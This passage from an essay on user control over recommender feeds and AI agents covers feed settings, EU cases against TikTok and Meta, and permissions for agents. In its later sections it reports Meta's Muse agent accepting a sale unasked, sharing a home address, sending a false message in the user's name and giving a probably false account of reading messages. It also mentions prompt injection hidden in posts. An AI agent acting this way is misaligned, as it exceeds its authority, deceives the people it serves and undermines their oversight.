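Suppose Omar opposes a bypass near his home and asks his feed to show only posts against it, because he is organising a campaign. He knows other people support the road, and he can withdraw the instruction at any time. The feed is one-sided, but it serves an aim he endorses, and nothing about it is hidden from him. If anything is wrong with it, it is the effect on public debate when everyone does the same. Lazar and colleagues point out that a person may want a healthy democracy but be unable to express that wish with any single click.

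His autonomy would be at risk if he forgot the instruction and, a year later, assumed the feed showed what the whole town thought, because he asked only for selected posts and did not agree to be misled about his neighbours. A permanent line at the top of the feed stating what it leaves out would protect him without overriding his choice of posts.

A second person, a retired teacher, used to read mostly about politics. Her feed kept suggesting videos about repairing clocks, and she now spends her evenings repairing them and is glad of it. The feed failed by the standard of her starting preferences, but that standard is weak because a system that protected her old tastes would have kept her from something she values. Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar point about a user who becomes interested in politics on his own and would be badly served by a system with an outdated picture of him.

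Her approval is good evidence but not conclusive, because the feed helped produce it. People drawn into a conspiracy theory are often glad too. A better test would be to tell her how the change came about, for example that the operator tried many topics and kept those that lengthened her visits, and then ask again. If she still approves of both the hobby and the method, there is little reason to think she lost autonomy. She may instead love the clocks but resent the method, in which case the feed benefited her even though the operator treated her badly. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, approval mostly persisted after this kind of disclosure.

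Bridget is the hardest case. She would put council notices above arguments about cyclists if she thought about it, but she never does. Nobody deceives her, and the app may even have a setting for local news. An operator could take her silence for satisfaction. In Lazar and colleagues' terms, the feed serves her revealed preferences (her choices among the options she notices) but not her considered preferences (the choices she would make with enough information, better options and more self-control).

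Delegation can be acceptable even if people don't regularly check it, since they delegate partly to avoid checking. Someone who knows roughly what her feed leaves out and does not care has made a decision, even if she never opens the settings. Bridget, by contrast, does not know that the notices exist. The operator could reasonably ask her now and then whether she wants more of something she has not been seeing, which would take her a few seconds. Waiting for her to find a setting puts the burden on the person who has the least reason to suspect a problem, regardless of what the setting would do.

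### Replacing the recommender with an agent of one's own

Lazar and colleagues propose a more radical remedy. They want language model agents to replace recommenders that depend on engagement, and they describe four parts that such a system would need:

- a description of the user's preferences, and of relevant values for society, which she can read and correct
- a record of what her feed has contained, so that the agent can notice if it is becoming repetitive
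- a way of finding posts and articles, either within a platform or by browsing the web
- a language model that uses all of this to decide what to show her and in what order.

Bridget could tell such an agent that she wants local notices, new research on knees and at most one argument a day. Because the model can read a post, it does not need data on how thousands of similar users reacted. That would remove one reason for mass tracking and one advantage of the largest platforms, whose predictions improve as they collect more data on behaviour. Lazar and colleagues expect that people could eventually run these agents on their own devices.

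Partial versions exist. *iAgent* (2025) describes an agent that sits between the user and a platform's recommender and reranks the results according to her instructions and its memory of her. *AgentRecommender* (2026) also puts a customisable recommender on the user's side. An agent that only reranks cannot show the user a notice that the platform never passed to it, so she still depends on the platform's choice of candidates.

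Finding candidate posts independently is one of four difficulties that Lazar and colleagues identify, none of which they consider prohibitive. Platforms have little reason to let outside agents collect their posts, and have already refused to share behavioural data with independent ranking services, citing competition and data protection law. The computation required is another difficulty. An agent that considers a thousand posts of a hundred words each has to read the equivalent of a novel every day to fill one person's feed. Prompt injection is a third, since any post could contain hidden instructions for agents to put it first.

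The fourth difficulty, modelling preferences, is the most serious for autonomy. The study of Twitter suggests that an agent that follows people's stated wishes may show them less of the other side. If the agent also gives weight to society's values, someone has to choose those values, and users may not enjoy the result. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, rankings intended to benefit society slightly worsened people's reported experiences and had no detectable effect on their well-being.

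Lazar and colleagues also warn that companies may add language models to their existing systems and keep tracking users. The resulting agent could be worse than today's feeds, because an operator that earns money from viewing time would know both what Bridget clicks on and what she has said about her worries and ambitions, and could use both to keep her in the app. Who runs the agent and how they make money therefore matter at least as much as whether the agent understands her.

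Even an agent that works only for Bridget would face the two selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose she tells it on Monday morning that she wants fewer arguments, then at eleven that night asks for the latest row about cyclists. Obeying would mean the morning's instruction counts for little, but refusing would overrule an adult who has made a clear request. She could decide in advance which instruction should win, or have the agent remind her of the first before it carries out the second.

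## User controls over what a feed shows

Until people have agents that choose posts for them, Bridget can influence her feed mainly through the settings its operator provides. A setting gives her control over the selection if it passes three tests:

1. She can find it.
2. It changes what she sees in the way it promises.
3. The change lasts until she reverses it.

Suppose a user's app has a switch for more local news. If the switch is five menus deep, she will probably never see it. If it only slightly raises the score of a council notice about roadworks, and a predicted reply still counts ten times as much as a like, the notice may not move up her feed. And if the switch turns off whenever she closes the app, she has to find it again the next time.

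Control over a feed is different from transparency, which is knowledge of how the feed selects posts. X publishes code for its feed, but a user who reads it still cannot change the weight of a reply. A user can also mute an account without knowing anything about ranking. Control also requires that users can change their choices later. If an app asks Bridget about personalisation only on the day she installs it, she has to make a permanent choice when she knows least about what the feed will do.

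### Buttons that reject a single post

The best-known test of these buttons is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study of YouTube with 22,722 participants. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the group, or nothing in the control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

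| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have received 100 unwanted recommendations would still get 89 after using YouTube's "Not interested" button. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is fair, since a person who rejects one video about a war may still want news of the war. But if the button only rejects one video, its label should make that clear.

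A later test had a very different result. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" on the homepage removed 88% of the recommendations on the topic there, more than any other method tested. It had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

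The two studies measured different things, and YouTube may have changed between them. The automated accounts also did nothing but reject the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as they pleased, and the videos they watched may have counteracted their rejections. If so, the button can work well, but only for the few people who use it that consistently.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed, so they could not use it, however well it worked.

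User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a feed's controls work. For *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues built an experimental feed with some settings that worked and some that had random effects. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not those settings worked, so an operator could raise its satisfaction scores by adding a control that does nothing. When the feed didn't do what people expected, they often blamed themselves.

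### Topic settings and resets

Other settings apply to whole subjects. Quick Online Tips' *How to Reset Your TikTok For You Page* (2026) lists TikTok's for the For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos. Users can filter out words and hashtags, and an AI version of the filter also catches synonyms and shows which ones it has added. "Manage topics" covers more than ten popular subjects, and users can choose to see more or less of each. A refresh option restarts the feed as if the user had just joined.

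A keyword filter follows a definite rule, so a user can check what it does. However, a filter for "diet" will miss a video captioned "what I eat in a day" unless its synonyms happen to cover that phrase. Topic controls, by contrast, can be too broad. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may love cookery videos but want none about losing weight, and a slider for food cannot separate the two.

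The refresh takes seven taps, starting from the user's profile. It clears the old recommendations but leaves the accounts the user follows unchanged. The feed then adapts again to what the user watches. If she lingers on the same videos as before, it may soon look much as it did, so the refresh passes the second test but may fail the third.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms, accused TikTok of giving users too little control. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in a type of video by recommending more of it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and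 vulnerable adults.

*TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, from the Society for Computers & Law, summarises the Commission's preliminary findings. Among other things, the Commission believes that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm could draw people into loops of similar videos. The algorithm treats watching and liking as signs of interest, so someone who repeatedly watches videos about weight loss gets more of them. According to the Commission, this repetition can increase sadness or anxiety, lower self-esteem, and worsen eating disorders and other existing conditions.

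The Commission also believes that TikTok's safeguards don't work. Measures to vary the recommendations do not sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. The "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something.

An invented example shows how a button can have an effect and still leave the feed the same. Suppose the app scores each video like this:

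score = 10 × (chance of watching to the end) + 5 × (chance of a like) − penalty

The penalty applies to videos similar to ones the user has rejected. She has an 80% chance of finishing a weight-loss video and a 5% chance of liking it. For a cookery video, the chances are 40% and 10%.

| Situation | Weight-loss video | Cookery video |
|---|---|---|
| Before she presses "not interested" | 8.25 | 4.5 |
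| After, with a penalty of 2 | 6.25 | 4.5 |
| After, with a penalty of 5 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| After, with a penalty of 2 and no weight on viewing time | −1.75 | 0.5 |

The app has registered her wish with a penalty of 2, but the weight-loss video still comes first. The operator can put the cookery video first by raising the penalty above 3.75 or ignoring viewing time.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences. One way it suggests redesigning the feed is to stop using viewing time as a signal. It also suggests making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly.

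Giving more weight to explicit preferences helps only people who express them. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to choose videos, that would also protect people who watch videos about self-harm but never press anything. *EU wil TikTok-algoritme aanpassen om schadelijke herhaling*, an article on the Dutch technology site Dutchcowboys, points out that people may finish a video because it surprises them or makes them uncomfortable, so finishing it doesn't necessarily mean they want more. But many people rarely press like, and without viewing time TikTok would have little information about what they enjoy. Likes can create loops too, so a user who likes every weight-loss video would still get more of them. TikTok could ignore viewing time only for sensitive subjects, but it would then have to decide which subjects those are.

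TikTok rejects the findings. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* quotes the company as calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok also says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. It offers many settings, but that doesn't rebut the charge that viewing time outweighs them. TikTok could test the charge with an experiment like Mozilla's, by ignoring the "not interested" button for a random group of users for a week and publishing how what they saw differed from what everyone else saw. Leaving people with a button that does nothing would raise ethical questions, so the test should exclude sensitive topics.

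These findings are an accusation by a regulator, not a final decision. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, will give its opinion. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The case may take a long time. The Commission opened it in February 2024, and ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster, lists the earlier stages:

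- **October 2025:** preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data
- **December 2025:** binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency, which closed that part of the case
- **February 2026:** preliminary findings on addictive design
- **July 2026:** preliminary findings on the protection of minors.

The February findings covered features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The November findings concern what the algorithm picks. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that an unnamed EU official, quoted by AFP, acknowledged that these findings target TikTok's engagement-based business model.

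### What European law requires of the controls

The November findings are based on TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks. Three other articles of the DSA deal more directly with the choices platforms give users.

Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call such interfaces dark patterns. The article's examples include making one option more prominent than another and repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice. It does not cover practices that fall under the EU's rules on data protection or unfair commercial practices, which are enforced separately.

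Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must also let users select and change their preferred one at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. A setting available only in an account menu would probably not meet this requirement.

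Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. The option does not have to be chronological. TikTok's version, introduced in 2023, replaced personal recommendations with videos popular locally and worldwide.

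Article 38 does not require platforms to make this option the default, and it does not improve the personalised feed for people who stay on it. European users had been able to turn off personalisation on TikTok for three years when the Commission found the app's other controls inadequate. Bridget wants recommendations with fewer arguments in them, but the law only gives her a choice between the operator's profile of her and no profile.

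Article 27 covers the first test of control fairly well. The second gets less protection, because a platform can describe a setting accurately and still give it very little weight. None of the three articles explicitly requires a choice to last after the user closes the app, which was the issue in a case against Meta.

### The Dutch ruling on a choice that lasts

Facebook and Instagram each had a chronological feed, but both switched back to the ranked feed when a user reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta in urgent proceedings before a general election on 29 October 2025. It argued that voters should be able to decide how they received news and political posts.

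On 2 October a judge at the Amsterdam District Court ruled largely in its favour. He found that people in the Netherlands could not make sufficiently free and autonomous choices about profiled recommendations, and that failing to keep a user's choice went against the DSA's purpose of giving users real control. He gave Meta two weeks to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible and to keep it on once a user had chosen it. The penalty was €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

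The judge's reasoning seems right. If Bridget opens an app ten times a day and has to select the chronological feed each time, she makes 300 selections a month to keep a preference she already expressed with the first. If she forgets, she gets the ranked feed. Meta could truthfully say that it never removed the option, but the app doesn't save her choice.

Meta announced that it would appeal. It argued that the Commission and European regulators should handle such questions, because courts in different countries could interpret the same European law differently. Uniform rules make sense for a service that operates across the EU, but regulators can take years, as the TikTok case shows, and the Dutch election was four weeks away. The ruling was an urgent, first-instance decision about users in one country, and courts elsewhere in the EU do not have to follow it.

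### Instructions in plain language

Language models let people describe what they want to see in a feed instead of looking for a setting that matches. In February 2026 Meta introduced such a feature on Threads, its text-based social network. A user writes a post that begins with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and Threads adjusts the feed for three days.

This is easy to use but does badly on the third test. Three days is about right for someone avoiding spoilers for a football match, but much too short for someone who never wants to see gambling advertisements again. The request is also a public post, so a person who asks for fewer posts about pregnancy after a miscarriage tells everyone who reads it something she may not have told her colleagues. She has to give up some control over who learns about her in order to gain some control over what her feed shows.

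*Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2025) tested a more thorough version. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky described the feed they wanted in ordinary language. The software turned each description into a plan for finding, filtering and ranking posts, and users could inspect and revise the plan. Over several weeks, participants used it to find new material and keep out irrelevant or toxic posts, but found that it took more effort than they were used to. The participants were few and had volunteered to build their own feeds, so the study can show that the method is workable, but not that most people would make the effort.

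A written instruction is harder to check than a keyword filter. If a user asks for "fewer pointless arguments", the model has to decide which arguments are pointless, and the user won't see the ones it removes. A list of recently hidden posts, with a one-sentence reason for each, would let the user correct the model.

### Feeds supplied by others

Some networks let users take their feed from someone other than the operator. In 2020 a Stanford University group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed this for the large platforms and called the outside services middleware. Bluesky has built it into its network:

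1. An outside server receives the network's public posts.
2. It selects some, puts them in order and sends back a list.
3. The Bluesky app fetches the posts on the list and displays them.

A Bluesky user can pin a custom feed in her app and keep it there until she removes it. The feed's supplier can choose from all the network's posts, which a browser extension can't do. In *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues counted tens of thousands of these feeds. One service, Skyfeed, hosted most of them, so a failure there would have disabled the feeds many people had chosen.

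Outside feeds do well on the first two tests, since Bluesky lists them in the app and different suppliers produce different selections. How long the choice lasts depends on the supplier. A volunteer who runs a feed about physiotherapy may get bored and stop, sell the feed, or start slipping in posts that promote a friend's clinic. The supplier can also learn which accounts request its feed, and a person's choice of a feed about addiction or bankruptcy may reveal more about her than most of her posts.

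If a social network does not support outside ranking software, that software has to run through a browser extension. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues used such extensions with some success, but the extensions did not work in phone apps, and a change to the platform's website can break such software without warning.

### Why few people change a default

Most people keep the default settings. About three quarters of the Americans recruited for the 2023 experiment on X were using the ranked feed, which was the default. An operator might conclude that people are happy with it and that regulators are giving too much attention to options hardly anyone wants.

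People may keep a default because they like it, because they don't know about the alternative, or because changing it takes effort. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein separated these possibilities for organ donation by asking people online whether they would be donors under different defaults. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to become donors. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed donors. With no default, everyone had to answer, and 79% chose to donate. The 42% figure was therefore a poor measure of what people wanted. The result might not carry over to feeds, where the stakes are lower, but an operator could find out by asking a random sample of users to try two feeds for a week each and then choose one.

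The objection is right that settings have a limit, since the people most at risk may be the least able to use them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), summarising the Commission's February case against TikTok, attributes the harm to compulsive use that people struggle to control. Someone in that state needs a feed that is reasonably safe before she changes any settings. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for what she saw just because a button was available seven taps away.

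Asking people more often only partly solves the problem, because constant prompts annoy them and can become a dark pattern under Article 25. An operator could ask once after a few weeks, when users know what the feed is like, and remember the answer. After that, only a substantial change to the feed would be a good reason to ask again.

### What people lose or keep when they switch off ranking

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. If a news site Bridget follows posts forty times a day and the council posts once, each new post pushes the council's notice further down, so she may miss it just as she did in the ranked feed. The chronological feeds in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram also showed more untrustworthy content than the ranked ones. A feed of popular videos avoids profiling, but it is little use to somebody mainly interested in repairing clocks.

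These costs are a reason to offer more than one alternative, but they do not justify resetting a person's choice. She may prefer a worse selection that she understands to a better one that she does not trust.

Switching off the ranking also leaves in place the accounts people followed because of it, as the experiment on X suggested. TikTok's refresh has the same problem. An operator could fix this by recording how each follow began. When Bridget turned off the ranking, the app would show her the accounts she had found through recommendations and let her unfollow any or all of them, though she might keep most.

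## Permission and human review before information is sent

Most of Bridget's control over a disclosure comes before the message goes out. If her mail agent tells an employer about a patient's divorce, she can apologise and ask the employer to delete the message, but the employer will still know, and someone there may have forwarded it or saved a copy. A feed setting is different because she can change it back if she dislikes the result.

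### Four ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each message, give standing permission, set rules in advance, or review messages after the agent sends them. The table shows how each would work for Bridget.

| Arrangement | Example | What she can stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each message | The agent shows her every draft and waits for an answer | Any message, before anyone receives it | She approves a draft without noticing the problem |
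| Standing permission | She selects "always allow" for email to insurers | Later messages, by withdrawing the permission | The permission covers situations she never thought of |
| Rules set in advance | The mail server delivers the agent's messages only to addresses on her list | Every message that breaks a rule, even while she is asleep | A harmful message complies with the rules |
| Review after sending | She reads a list of sent messages every evening | A repeat of the mistake, and sometimes its spread | The recipient has already read the message |

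Rules are most dependable when ordinary software enforces them. If Bridget writes "never send clinical notes to employers" in the agent's instructions, the language model has to recognise both clinical notes and employers, and it may get either wrong. If the mail server refuses every address that is not on her list, the agent can't email an unlisted address even if it misjudges the recipient. But the server would also block a message to a new insurer until she added the address, and it would still let the agent send the wrong notes to an insurer already on the list.

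Review after sending works best when the information stays posted. Shane Mac's bank balances were on his company's Slack for about two hours, and removing the post kept colleagues who had not yet looked from seeing them. But nobody can take back a home address once a stranger has read it. The "undo" button in some mail programs works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it, so it helps only if the user is watching when the agent presses send.

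Letting an agent read something already discloses it to the agent's operator. In *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can later withdraw access, but cannot take back what the agent has already read. OpenAI's "dots", assistants that keep working in the background, have a similar limit. Users can stop them from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete information the agent received earlier.

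### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let Meta's Muse agent sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, and without his knowledge, Muse had agreed to a deal with a stranger and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was not there.

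He later learned that an "always allow" permission had enabled the disclosure. He had granted it when he first let Muse use his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He told the Associated Press that he had still expected the agent to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

Sellers normally give buyers a pickup address once they have agreed on a sale, so the address went to the kind of person who usually receives it. But Robb had not agreed to this sale or to a visit that night. If Muse had asked him only whether to accept the offer, he could have stopped everything that followed without having to approve every message.

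The message that Robb was at home is a different kind of failure, because Muse made a false statement in his name rather than revealing a stored fact. No data-access setting would have covered that. To prevent it, Robb would have needed a rule against confirming his whereabouts, or a chance to see the message before it was sent.

Muse also seems to have suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum price he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged this error without further comment. Apparently, nothing prevented the language model from going below that minimum. Marketplace software could enforce a minimum by rejecting any lower offer, whatever the agent wrote to the buyer.

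This sale is an example of what a person may fail to foresee when granting a broad permission, though one sale cannot show how often Muse makes such mistakes. A narrower permission would specify the information, the recipient, the condition for sharing and when the permission ends, for example "give my pickup address to a buyer whose offer I have accepted, until the keyboard is sold".

A permission should also separate using information from sharing it. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 older adults talked to an AI care assistant over three days and reported how comfortable they were with different uses of their data. They were generally more comfortable with the assistant using the data to personalise its support than with sharing it with clinicians or caregivers. Their comfort also varied with the type of data. The researchers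 treat this part of the study as exploratory, but it suggests that a single "always allow" button covers uses of data that people feel differently about.

### Whether Muse read messages without permission

Everyone agrees that Robb gave permission in the keyboard case, but Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., says he never gave Muse permission to read his messages. He was texting a podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column. It also pointed out a message from his editor. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten remembered explicitly refusing the agent access to his messages.

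When Aten asked how it knew, Muse replied that it had seen only notifications, not the messages themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he then found that Muse had been syncing his Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462. Aten did not know how many messages that represented, but the finding does not fit Muse's explanation.

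Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the feature is "entirely opt-in". A user has to turn on both Muse's Messages connector and Full Disk Access, an Apple permission that lets a program read almost everything on a Mac. Aten said he had not turned on either.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) added code to his own Mac app to test whether a program could get around the permission. macOS blocked the app from reading the Messages database. When he tried to reach the database through another program that had Full Disk Access, a confirmation prompt appeared. He concluded that Muse probably could not have read the messages unless Aten had allowed access, and that its story about notifications was invented.

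This test supports Meta's account of how macOS works, but it does not show that Aten knowingly agreed to the access. He could have turned it on during set-up without realising what it covered, or the cause could be something Reece did not test. Nobody has published evidence that settles the question. The case also shows a weakness in supervising an agent by asking it what it did, because Aten received a confident explanation that was probably false.

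### Apple's new controls

On 2 October 2026, days after the dispute, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. It did not name Muse or any other product. According to Lung (2026), in *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps*, Apple warned that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that Apple also said access to messages can compromise the privacy of the other people in those conversations.

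Apple created Full Disk Access for programs such as backup software, which have to copy everything. A program cannot grant itself the permission, so the user has to switch it on in the Mac's settings. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, explains that the permission is riskier with an agent because an agent can interpret files and act on what it finds, while backup software just copies them. Many agents now request Full Disk Access. Since August, for example, ChatGPT's Mac app has offered to read and send text messages for users who turn it on.

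In the second test version of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, the default button when a user adds a program is "Choose Folders". To give full access instead, the user must confirm each type of exposed data with a separate red button, enter a password and confirm again (Tsai, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, 2026). A warning symbol then stays beside the program in the settings.

Apple also made control of other programs a separate permission. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* gives the example of letting an agent work with Mail but not Messages. Users can make a program ask every time it needs access, and an indicator in the menu bar shows when one program is controlling another. IBTimes Australia expects the public release in December.

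Users can choose in advance which folders or apps an agent can access, and the operating system enforces that choice. This is an improvement because an agent cannot leak what it has never been able to read. Someone who wants help with invoices can give an agent access to her invoice folder but not to her medical letters.

The controls do much less to limit what an agent sends. They would not have prevented the visit to Robb's house, since Muse took the address from his Marketplace profile and sent it through Facebook. An agent allowed to use Mail can still email the wrong person. Even the option to ask every time applies to app access, so the user may approve it without learning who will receive the information.

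Existing permissions also remain in force. An agent that was given full access in September keeps it unless the user changes the setting, and people who do not remember granting access have little reason to check. Apple could show everyone a list of the programs that already have full access and ask them to confirm each one.

Narrow permissions may also be awkward to use. Programs cannot tell macOS which folders they need or find out which ones the user has chosen, so Tsai expects developers will have to send people to the settings with written instructions. Tsai's companion post, *System & App Protection Override* (2026), describes the permission for controlling other apps as confusing, partly because several settings use the word "control" for different things. If the safe choice takes too long to set up, some people will grant everything instead. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls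 to prevent AI agents from running amok* notes that users can still do this, which is the basic limit of the controls.

### What people allow when an agent asks

A better permission screen helps only if people make good decisions with it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this with 205 American adults. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share with tools, such as a travel booking service, to complete a task. For each type of data, they could choose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

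| Type of task | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% |

On average, people gave a permanent answer in less than half of their decisions and wanted the agent to ask again in the rest. Their answers also differed within a type of task. For travel, they chose "always share" in 50.8% of decisions about a weather tool but only 17.8% of those about cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A single permission for "travel" would therefore be too broad for many people.

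In five of the 20 questions, the agent mistakenly asked for data the task did not require. When the agent asked only for necessary data, 82.8% of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once. When it also asked for unnecessary data, 74.4% did. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%.

Wu and colleagues conclude that mistakes make people more cautious. Automatic sharing may have fallen partly because five questions give people fewer chances to choose "always share" than the other 15 do. This difference cannot explain the rise in refusals, which is therefore stronger evidence that people noticed something wrong.

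Almost all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and none made the appropriate choice for every item. When they wrongly believed an item was necessary, they allowed it to be shared about 78% of the time. Even when they correctly judged it unnecessary, they allowed it in 37.6% of cases. They were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive, and withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of the cases where the task required one.

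The scenarios were invented, so nobody's data was at stake. But the researchers asked about privacy at the start and included a warning with every permission question. Busy people using a real agent get no such reminders and may allow more.

### Whether people notice leaks in a draft

Approving a finished message should be easier than approving access to data, because the person can see what the recipient will see. Zhang, Guo and Li tested how well people review such messages in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024). They gave each of 300 American adults one of six situations from PrivacyLens, such as replying to a mother who asks about work. Participants first wrote their own reply, then read one by an AI agent and chose between them or said that both looked good. Every agent reply contained information that should have been kept private in that situation. The researchers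 mentioned privacy only after participants had chosen, then asked them to rate how harmful it would be to disclose each sensitive item.

Participants' own replies disclosed an average of 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful, compared with 55.0% in the replies they accepted. The second figure counts "both look good" as accepting the agent's reply, which is reasonable because a real agent would send its draft if the user had no objection. It falls to 38.4% if only clear preferences for the agent's reply are counted. The number of people whose chosen reply contained at least one item they considered harmful rose from 71 to 181.

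Only 85 participants (28.3%) rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason. Others rejected it because it did not sound like them, which protected their information by chance. Many who accepted it liked its tone or wording, so a draft can pass review because it is well written.

The experiment's figures don't show how often today's agents would cause this harm, because its agents ran on models that are now old and the researchers selected replies that leaked. But Zhang and colleagues point out that participants had just written their own reply, which they could compare with the draft. People who use an agent to avoid writing would have no such comparison and might notice even fewer leaks.

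Most participants (63.7%) said they preferred to review an agent's reply before it was sent. They were right to want this, though most of them had just done it poorly. A prompt such as "This tells your mother about a confidential strategy at your company. Send it?" would direct attention to the recipient and the information, while "Approve this draft?" lets the reader judge the prose instead.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

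Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The two experiments are consistent with this bias, but neither rules out other explanations. Someone who accepted a draft that leaked information may have trusted the agent, or may have been thinking about tone and missed the leak. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show people the same draft and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it. Wu and colleagues interpret the 78% figure as a sign that people believe an agent even when it is wrong, but participants may also have misjudged for themselves what the task required. The experiment with the deceptive video assistant provides clearer evidence of overreliance, because people's confidence stayed the same when the assistant's answers became false.

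Approval fatigue, a decline in attention as requests pile up, is plausible, and researchers have long described it with phone permissions and other prompts. Neither of these experiments measured it. Zhang and colleagues had each person review one draft, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on fatigue but did not test whether people answered later questions less carefully than the first. Neither experiment shows how many approvals it takes before people stop reading.

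Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that early testers complained they could not dismiss the Mac's new indicator, even for programs they had already approved, such as those that arrange windows. Warnings like this can become a nuisance, and a person who sees the same symbol all day because of a harmless program may ignore it when an agent causes it. The complaints were comments on Reddit, so they don't measure how common the problem is.

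People may also trust software more than themselves. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy across apps, then showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine imaginary AI agents that could help. The three favourites all dealt with information people had already shared and could act partly or fully by themselves. One would check how a user's preferences had changed and adjust old posts to match. Participants expressed more trust in the AI's accuracy than in their own efforts.

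They may be right about this task. Somebody with thousands of old posts on several networks will never check them all, so even a mediocre program could find more than she would. But participants were judging drawings, and the study did not measure whether an AI would be more accurate. Their confidence also does not justify trusting an AI with new messages. In the experiment with drafts, people who wrote for themselves disclosed much less than the agent did.

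The preference for cleaning up afterwards is understandable, since it requires no work when information is shared. Later cleanup suits old photographs, which new people could otherwise keep finding for years, but it would not have helped Robb once the buyer had his address.

### How much review achieves

Suppose an agent for a group of clinics makes 200 disclosures a day, four of which are wrong. A reviewer takes ten seconds over each message and catches 60% of the wrong ones she sees. The agent waits for her decision on those messages and sends the rest immediately. The average number of wrong disclosures that still go out is:

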